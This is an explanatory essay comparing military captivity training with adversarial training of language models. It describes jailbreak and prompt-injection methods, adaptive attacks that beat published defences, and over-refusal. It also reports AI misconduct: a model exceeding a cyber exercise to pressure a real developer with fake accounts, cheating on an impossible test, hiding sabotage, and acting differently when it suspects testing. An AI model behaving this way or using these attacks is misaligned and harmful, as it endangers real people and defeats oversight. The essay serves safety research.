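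People are too slow and expensive to supply all the examples that training needs, so developers also train language models to attack. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that work and so makes similar attempts more likely. The attacker may then keep repeating one trick. OpenAI observed that automated attackers often reused known strategies or came up with new ones that did not work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes giving the attacker an extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones.

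The attacker that produced the resignation letter could test a draft injection in a simulator before using it. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's predicted reasoning and actions, which the attacker used to revise the draft. Outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expected its own attacker to have an advantage over them. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that were still succeeding.

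An attacker and a defender can also train together, so each must keep adjusting to the other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared this with training only one of them. A defender that trained alone against fixed attacks quickly learned to resist almost all of them, but did poorly on different kinds of tests. An attacker that trained alone kept succeeding, but partly by rewriting harmful requests so much that their meaning changed. When both trained together, the defender did badly at first but ended up more robust.

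OpenAI uses a similar design on a much larger scale. The company says its attacker, GPT-Red, trains at the same time as a varied group of defending models (The Hacker News, 2026). The variety probably matters because an attacker that faces only one defender can specialize in that defender's quirks. OpenAI used as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training. It used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's hardest test of direct injections, that model failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier.

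Continuous adversarial training uses small numerical disturbances instead of written attacks. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the developer adds the disturbances to those numbers while training the model to respond correctly. Much of the original formula applies again, because the numbers can change by tiny amounts and $\mathcal{S}$ can again limit the size of the change. However, a disturbance may not correspond to any real text, and a persuasive story may change the numbers by far more than the limit allows.

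Researchers have to test whether the protection from continuous adversarial training carries over to written attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tested this with six jailbreak methods, four that add strings of tokens to a request and two that work on the whole prompt. It tried each jailbreak prompt five times, and also compared the quality of the model's ordinary answers with that of a reference model's answers.

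### A worked example

Suppose a model complies with 40 per cent of jailbreaks that either put a harmful request in a fictional story or disguise it in code. The model also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests. Its developer then trains it only on the fictional-story jailbreaks. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
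| Story attacks that succeed (practised) | 40% | 2% |
| Coded attacks that succeed (not practised) | 40% | 28% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 5% |

A test that used only stories would give an attack success rate of 2 per cent. If attackers use stories and code equally, the true rate is 15 per cent. If they notice that stories no longer work and switch to code, it is 28 per cent.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each story attack has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 15 attempts has a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

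Suppose the model receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, with the attempts split evenly between the two kinds. Training stops 250 attacks that would have succeeded, but the model refuses 30,000 more harmless requests, or 120 for every attack prevented. That may be justified if the attackers want help with biological weapons, but not if they want rude jokes.

The developer could train on coded attacks next. This would probably lower the 28 per cent, but a third kind of attack might still work.

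### Attacks designed to beat the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence may do far better against it than the example suggests. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used adaptive attacks, which are tuned to each defence, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

Three of the defences trained models on examples of attacks. One, MetaSecAlign, let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of injections, but an adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Adaptive attacks on the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, succeeded every time. Many of the successful attacks imitated instructions from the system's operator. The models had evidently learned to recognize the attacks in their training rather than to work out whose instructions to follow.

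Nasr and colleagues saw the same failure as in the early work on images. They argued that adversarial training gives meaningful protection only if the developer searches for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack the search covers.

Even this may not be enough. Another of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, trained an injection detector with a min-max method, and the adaptive attack still got past it in every case. The most likely explanation is that the training attacks were weaker than the later ones.

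Secrecy did not help much either. A defence called MELON relied on a hidden check, but the attack beat it 76 per cent of the time when the attackers did not know about the check, and 95 per cent of the time when they knew exactly how it worked.

These results are strong evidence against judging a defence by a fixed list of old attacks, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do to a commercial service. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work on each defence. A company can limit repeated attempts and close suspicious accounts. Most of the 12 defences were also research prototypes, tested one at a time.

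### Results for current systems

The newest commercial models were trained against much stronger attackers and do much better. The table compares each with an earlier model from the same company. The OpenAI figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and, for cybersecurity, a separate OpenAI post. The Anthropic figures come from Digital Applied's 2026 summary of Anthropic's system card.

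| Test | Models compared | What it counts | Earlier | Newer |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Indirect injections by the developer's automated attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Failures per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Injections collected by Gray Swan, an outside testing firm | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Requests not refused | 41% | 8.5% |
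| Adaptive injections in coding tasks | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | Successful attacks | 2.09% | 0.41% |

Astra's failures fell 18-fold on the company's automated injections but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. The company's test uses GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker that Astra trained against. The two tests use different measures, but that does not seem to explain the gap. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the Gray Swan rate would have fallen from about 2.1 to 0.6 per cent per attempt, still only a three- to fourfold improvement. Training probably protected Astra most against the attacks it had practised and partly against others, although the two tests also used different tasks.

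OpenAI tested this transfer more directly. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused most of the attacks in these tests. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could hold a conversation and change strategy. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training. This is the best evidence so far that a commercial model's robustness can extend to attacks it hasn't practised against.

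The comparison with older models is less informative because OpenAI's attackers wrote the fixed prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to do badly on them. A new model could look better just because the prompts weren't written to jailbreak it.

The low percentages also need careful interpretation when attackers can try many times. The Anthropic test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41 per cent figure could be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, in which case 200 independent attempts would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. It could also be the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, which would make the model far more secure. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, a closely related model, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but was about as vulnerable as its recent predecessors to injections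 and other attacks in general.

Outside researchers have found that persistent attacks can still succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The three models resisted most attacks, and disguising a request in altered text rarely worked. Most of the successful attacks kept adjusting to the model's responses.

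By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that disguised text was the most effective of five kinds of attack on seven smaller models (3 to 14 billion parameters). Anthropic's models may have had more training against it. Size alone is a less likely explanation, since it did not predict robustness among the seven.

AI systems are also vulnerable in long conversations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, attributes the success of attacks spread over several messages partly to safety training that consists mostly of short, single exchanges. Developers can include longer conversations in training, as long as they know which kinds to include.

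A newer version of a model can also be less robust than an earlier one. The three Anthropic models did not become steadily harder to jailbreak. In October 2026 the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its external biological filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that this variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, whereas the earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown refusals under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Versions with all their filters on had refused throughout, so the public service would have been protected, but only by the external filters.

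Companies therefore retest old attacks and look for new ones. A good test result is still reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when it detects no signs of a test. OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that learns to refuse jailbreaks may also refuse innocent requests that resemble them, such as a novelist asking how a character would poison someone or a nurse asking which doses are fatal. The attack success rate doesn't measure this over-refusal, and a developer can bring the rate to zero by making the model refuse everything.

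How much this training reduces a model's willingness to help with harmless requests seems to depend heavily on the method. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one 14-billion-parameter model that trained alongside an attacker complied with 94.8 per cent of harmless requests. When the attacker and defender could also reason privately before writing, compliance rose to 96.9 per cent. Private reasoning raised compliance more in two other cases, but only to 93.6 per cent and 80.6 per cent.

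Commercial models can become more robust without refusing more requests overall. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI changed many parts of the training at once, so adversarial training may still have caused some extra refusals that other improvements outweighed. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the simulated attacks and one without, and give both the same harmless requests.

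Training against indirect injections should cause less of this problem than training against jailbreaks, because the correct response is to finish the user's task rather than refuse it. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's report that hardening Gemini barely affected its normal work. The risk is that the model will also ignore legitimate instructions in ordinary documents, such as a note in a shared file that the user wanted it to follow.

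Developers can also choose which users face more refusals. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Most people avoid the extra refusals, but a legitimate security researcher flagged by mistake may get much less help.

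## Which lessons carry over from captivity training to AI

Captivity courses and adversarial training both use practice attacks to build resistance to real ones, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two, so any lesson carried over is an inference. A soldier and a language model may respond to similar training for different reasons, so developers need evidence from AI systems before they rely on a lesson from soldiers.

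AI researchers have borrowed the idea of inoculation, though not from the military. *Proactive Defense* (2025) draws on the theory of inoculation against persuasion but applies it to texts rather than models. One AI agent lists the fallacies in an article, and another rewrites the article to correct them.

"Inoculation prompting" has even less in common with captivity training, because the model never practises resisting anything. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that developers whose training data contains bad behaviour add an instruction that openly asks for it, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model is then less likely to misbehave when nobody asks it to. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that models trained this way were much less vulnerable to attack than models given ordinary fine-tuning, and about as capable.

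### Vary the attacks

In Driskell and colleagues' experiments, people trained to work amid noise also coped with time pressure. Language models generalize less reliably, and those trained on a few familiar kinds of attack often fail against attacks tuned to their defences. Even a change of language can be enough to get past such training. In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on jailbreaks in many languages. Across languages, jailbreaks succeeded 71 per cent less often than after similar training in English only.

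This supports practising with more kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that variety helps against attacks left out of the practice. Better evidence comes from training that rewards general good conduct. OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and reported broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated this with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. GPT-OSS-20B behaved better in areas the training had not covered and was harder to corrupt with a hostile persona. The results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

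Varied training can also teach the wrong general lesson. Navy officers at the San Diego survival school may have resisted partly to get a good mark, a motive that would not help them in a real camp. Similarly, a model may learn to do whatever it predicts its automated grader will reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

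The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. The grader's influence on coding style also tended to grow during the run, while differences between other authorities, such as users and developers, mattered about as much as before.

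This may not happen in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, since training runs differ in length and in what they reward.

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the answers themselves, it is:

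$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

- $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait.
- $T$ is the average of $s$ over the model's answers, and $\Delta T$ is how much that average changes in one training step.
- $\omega$ is the factor by which the step changes an answer's probability.
- $\operatorname{Cov}$, the covariance, is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to show more of the trait.

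If half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of those answers 10 per cent more likely and all the others 10 per cent less likely, the flattering share rises to 55 per cent. The rise is the same whether the developer was trying to reward flattery or something that happened to go with it. In tests on a small language model, the equation closely predicted how much a user's wrong hints would influence the model's answers to arithmetic questions.

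Pleasing the grader could spread in the same way, and more varied training might speed this up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for why traits spread in training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many settings. Working out what the grader wants is one such strategy because it can earn a reward on every task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind.

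Developers should vary the attacks, because narrow practice leaves obvious gaps. But Højmark and colleagues warn that adding scenarios may not stop a model from trying to please the grader. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims, so the reward doesn't favour either.

### Make the exercise convincing

The Swedish captivity school worried that trainees would calm themselves by remembering that it was only an exercise. AI developers face a similar problem, called evaluation awareness, when a model recognizes that it is probably being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's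 *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic therefore examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and used a judge model to decide whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it had done so in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little information about how those choices changed, so readers cannot tell how much to discount the results.

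Reading what a model writes is not enough to establish whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72 per cent) but disclosed this more often (11 per cent).

Some evidence suggests that models look safer than they are when they know they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. This makes it hard to know why a newer model scores better on a safety test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether some recent Claude models improved because of better training or because they noticed the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's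 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

More convincing tests would help, and developers can train AI systems to write them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to look for hidden bad behaviour in other models. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as a much larger model's, even though they did not reward realism directly.

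But a model can also mistake reality for a test. In a cybersecurity exercise run by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

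*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

It is sometimes easier to understand why a model mistakes a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. The evaluators had accidentally connected them to the internet.

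The lesson about realism carries over to AI, but for a different reason. Captivity schools use realism so that trainees can practise while afraid. Developers need it so that a model doesn't learn to behave well only when it sees signs of a test. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which safety training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

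Realism alone is unlikely to be enough, because UK AISI found in an earlier study that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. A better aim is for a model to behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. This would prevent both mistakes, since a model that treats every target as possibly real has no reason to attack one it thinks is simulated.

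### Teach recovery after a partial failure

Under American doctrine, prisoners who give in to coercion should recover and resist again. Safety training for language models long neglected the equivalent skill. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that this training mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's answer, so models learned to open with a refusal but not to stop once they had started helping.

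An attacker can get a harmful answer from a model by writing the start of the answer and having the model continue it. Llama 2 refused almost all of a set of dangerous requests, but gave harmful answers to about 42 per cent of them when the first five tokens were supplied.

Qi and colleagues then trained the model on examples of recovery. Each contained a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer (of varying length, up to about 100 tokens) and then a refusal. The training rewarded only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful opening. Afterwards the five-token attack worked about 3 per cent of the time. The training also roughly halved the success rate of an attack that adds a calculated string to the request, from about 37 to 18 per cent, although the examples did not include that attack.

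Later methods let a model recover in other ways. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) taught models to produce a special token that discards what they have written and then start again. This cut the share of unsafe answers from 6.1 to 1.5 per cent in a version of Llama 3. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) needs no extra training. Partway through an answer, it inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, which prompts the model to reconsider. Models then refused nearly every harmful request, even when the attacker had supplied thousands of tokens of the answer.

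Recovery is probably the lesson that carries over best, because the weakness is similar and researchers have tested the remedy directly. However, Circuit Breakers, which was also meant to interrupt a model partway through a harmful answer, was one of the defences that adaptive attacks beat every time. Recovery is also useful only if the chatbot stops before it explains the dangerous step, just as a prisoner has to recover before giving away a secret.

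Recovery training may help AI agents more than chatbots, because agents often take several steps before doing harm. The agent that wrote a resignation letter on a stranger's instructions could still have stopped before sending it. Developers could train agents on tasks that begin with the agent already partly deceived, and reward them for stopping, undoing what they can and telling the user.

### Keep the attacks beatable

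Waterboarding made every Navy student comply, which may have taught them to expect defeat. Nothing suggests that failure discourages an AI model in this way. Adversarial training corrects a model's failures, so an attack that always succeeds may be especially useful if the developer can show the model the right response.

Reinforcement learning is different because the model has to find the right response itself. Soubki and colleagues' equation shows why this can fail. If no answer shows a trait, $s$ is the same for every answer, so the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread.

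Suppose a developer trains a model by sampling 16 answers to each attack and rewarding those that resist it. If the model resists one time in ten, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one of the 16 answers will earn a reward. If it resists one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.6 per cent. When all 16 fail, the model learns nothing and the computing power is wasted. The developer can start with easier attacks or supply some correct answers first, much as an instructor teaches responses in the classroom before the mock interrogation.

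Unbeatable tasks can do harm in other ways. UK AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake in the setup. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. If this happened in training and the cheating earned a reward, the model would learn to cheat.

A model may also find a response that defeats the attack but is useless, like the image classifiers that gave every picture the same label. This happens because training rewards a bad solution, not because the model loses confidence, though it may look like learned helplessness. The lesson therefore only partly carries over. Developers can use attacks that always beat a model, as long as a good response exists and the training can lead the model to it.

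### Measure resistance to new attacks

Passing a captivity course, or feeling confident after it, is weak evidence that a trainee could resist a real interrogator. AI developers have the same problem when they retest a model on attacks it was trained to resist. Adaptive attacks have shown that a near-perfect score on such tests can be misleading.

A model's statements about itself are the closest equivalent to a trainee's confidence. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A questionnaire would have shown that the model recognized the danger, but not that it would attack anyway.

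A model's written reasoning may not match its actions either. UK AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage a task. When Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Claude models.

Even new attacks can give a misleading result if the model recognizes the test. Højmark and colleagues saw OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treat a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and write the code the user preferred. The model appeared to put the user first, but it may only have done what it guessed the evaluators wanted.

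This lesson carries over fully, and AI developers can follow it much more easily than survival schools can. They can keep some kinds of attack out of training and have a separate team write the tests. They can also check whether a test can catch a bad model. Rosu and Wang planted hidden behaviour in some models to see whether their auditor would find it, and included normal models to see whether it would raise false alarms. Earlier, when they rewarded the auditor only for alarming results, it learned to manufacture them.

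### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of captivity training is about stress. A language model has no cortisol and doesn't get tired, so controlled breathing and limits on the length of an exercise have no obvious equivalent for AI. A model may do worse in a long conversation, but the remedy is probably practice rather than rest.

Developers also change a model's parameters directly, whereas an instructor can only give a trainee experiences and advice. This makes the training more powerful, but it can also affect behaviour nobody was trying to alter. Models are also not always passive in training. Højmark and Newman (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, unprompted, that its actions might shape future models.

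In the examples studied, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers shared. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so avoid correction. A soldier could likewise tell instructors what they wanted to hear, but he would still learn something from the course.

A soldier may face only a few mock interrogations in a career, while a model can practise against millions of attacks. The soldier's overlearned responses fade within weeks, but the model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them. Later training for another purpose can undo some of the protection. This repetition during practice also gives the model many chances to find an unintended way of earning rewards.

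Every copy of a model has the same parameters, which is ideal for experiments but a serious weakness in use, because a jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Prisoners differ in knowledge and temperament, so a trick that fools one may fail on the next. Prisoners in Hanoi also used a tap code to warn one another about the interrogators' questions. Copies of a chatbot normally cannot warn one another, though a company that notices a new attack can update them all at once.

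Someone attacking a chatbot can also retry far more often than a captor can. A prisoner remembers earlier interrogations and may become warier, but a chatbot usually starts each conversation with no memory of previous attacks.

Holding out most of the time and recovering after a failure may be a very good result for a prisoner, but if a model can explain how to make a dangerous weapon, one complete answer could be enough to cause a disaster. A company can limit how often people try to get such an answer on its own service, but not on a model that anyone can download.

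### A test of varied practice

An experiment could show whether training on varied attacks teaches a model to resist attackers or only to satisfy graders. Researchers would copy one model several times and train every copy on the same number of simulated attacks. Half the copies would face one kind of attack, such as harmful requests hidden in fictional stories, and the other half would face six kinds. Each group would need several copies, each trained on its examples in a different order, because the results of training can vary by chance.

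The researchers would then test every copy with kinds of attack that neither group had practised against, using an attacker that adjusts to each copy's answers. Half the test conversations would contain obvious signs of an evaluation, and the other half would imitate real use as closely as possible. The researchers would also count how often each copy refused harmless requests.

If variety teaches a general skill, the copies that practised against six kinds of attack should do better in both the realistic conversations and the obvious tests. If it teaches them to please the grader, most of their advantage should appear in the obvious tests. The copies might still recognize the realistic conversations as tests, so the researchers should also use Højmark and colleagues' method. They would teach some copies that the grader rewards resisting and others that it rewards complying, then measure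 how much the copies change their behaviour to match.

The researchers would need about 1,350 independent attacks on each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 10 to 7 per cent. That is more than the number of Americans held prisoner during the Vietnam War. Attacks on the same copy are not fully independent, so the number needed would be higher, but an automated attacker could easily run that many attacks.
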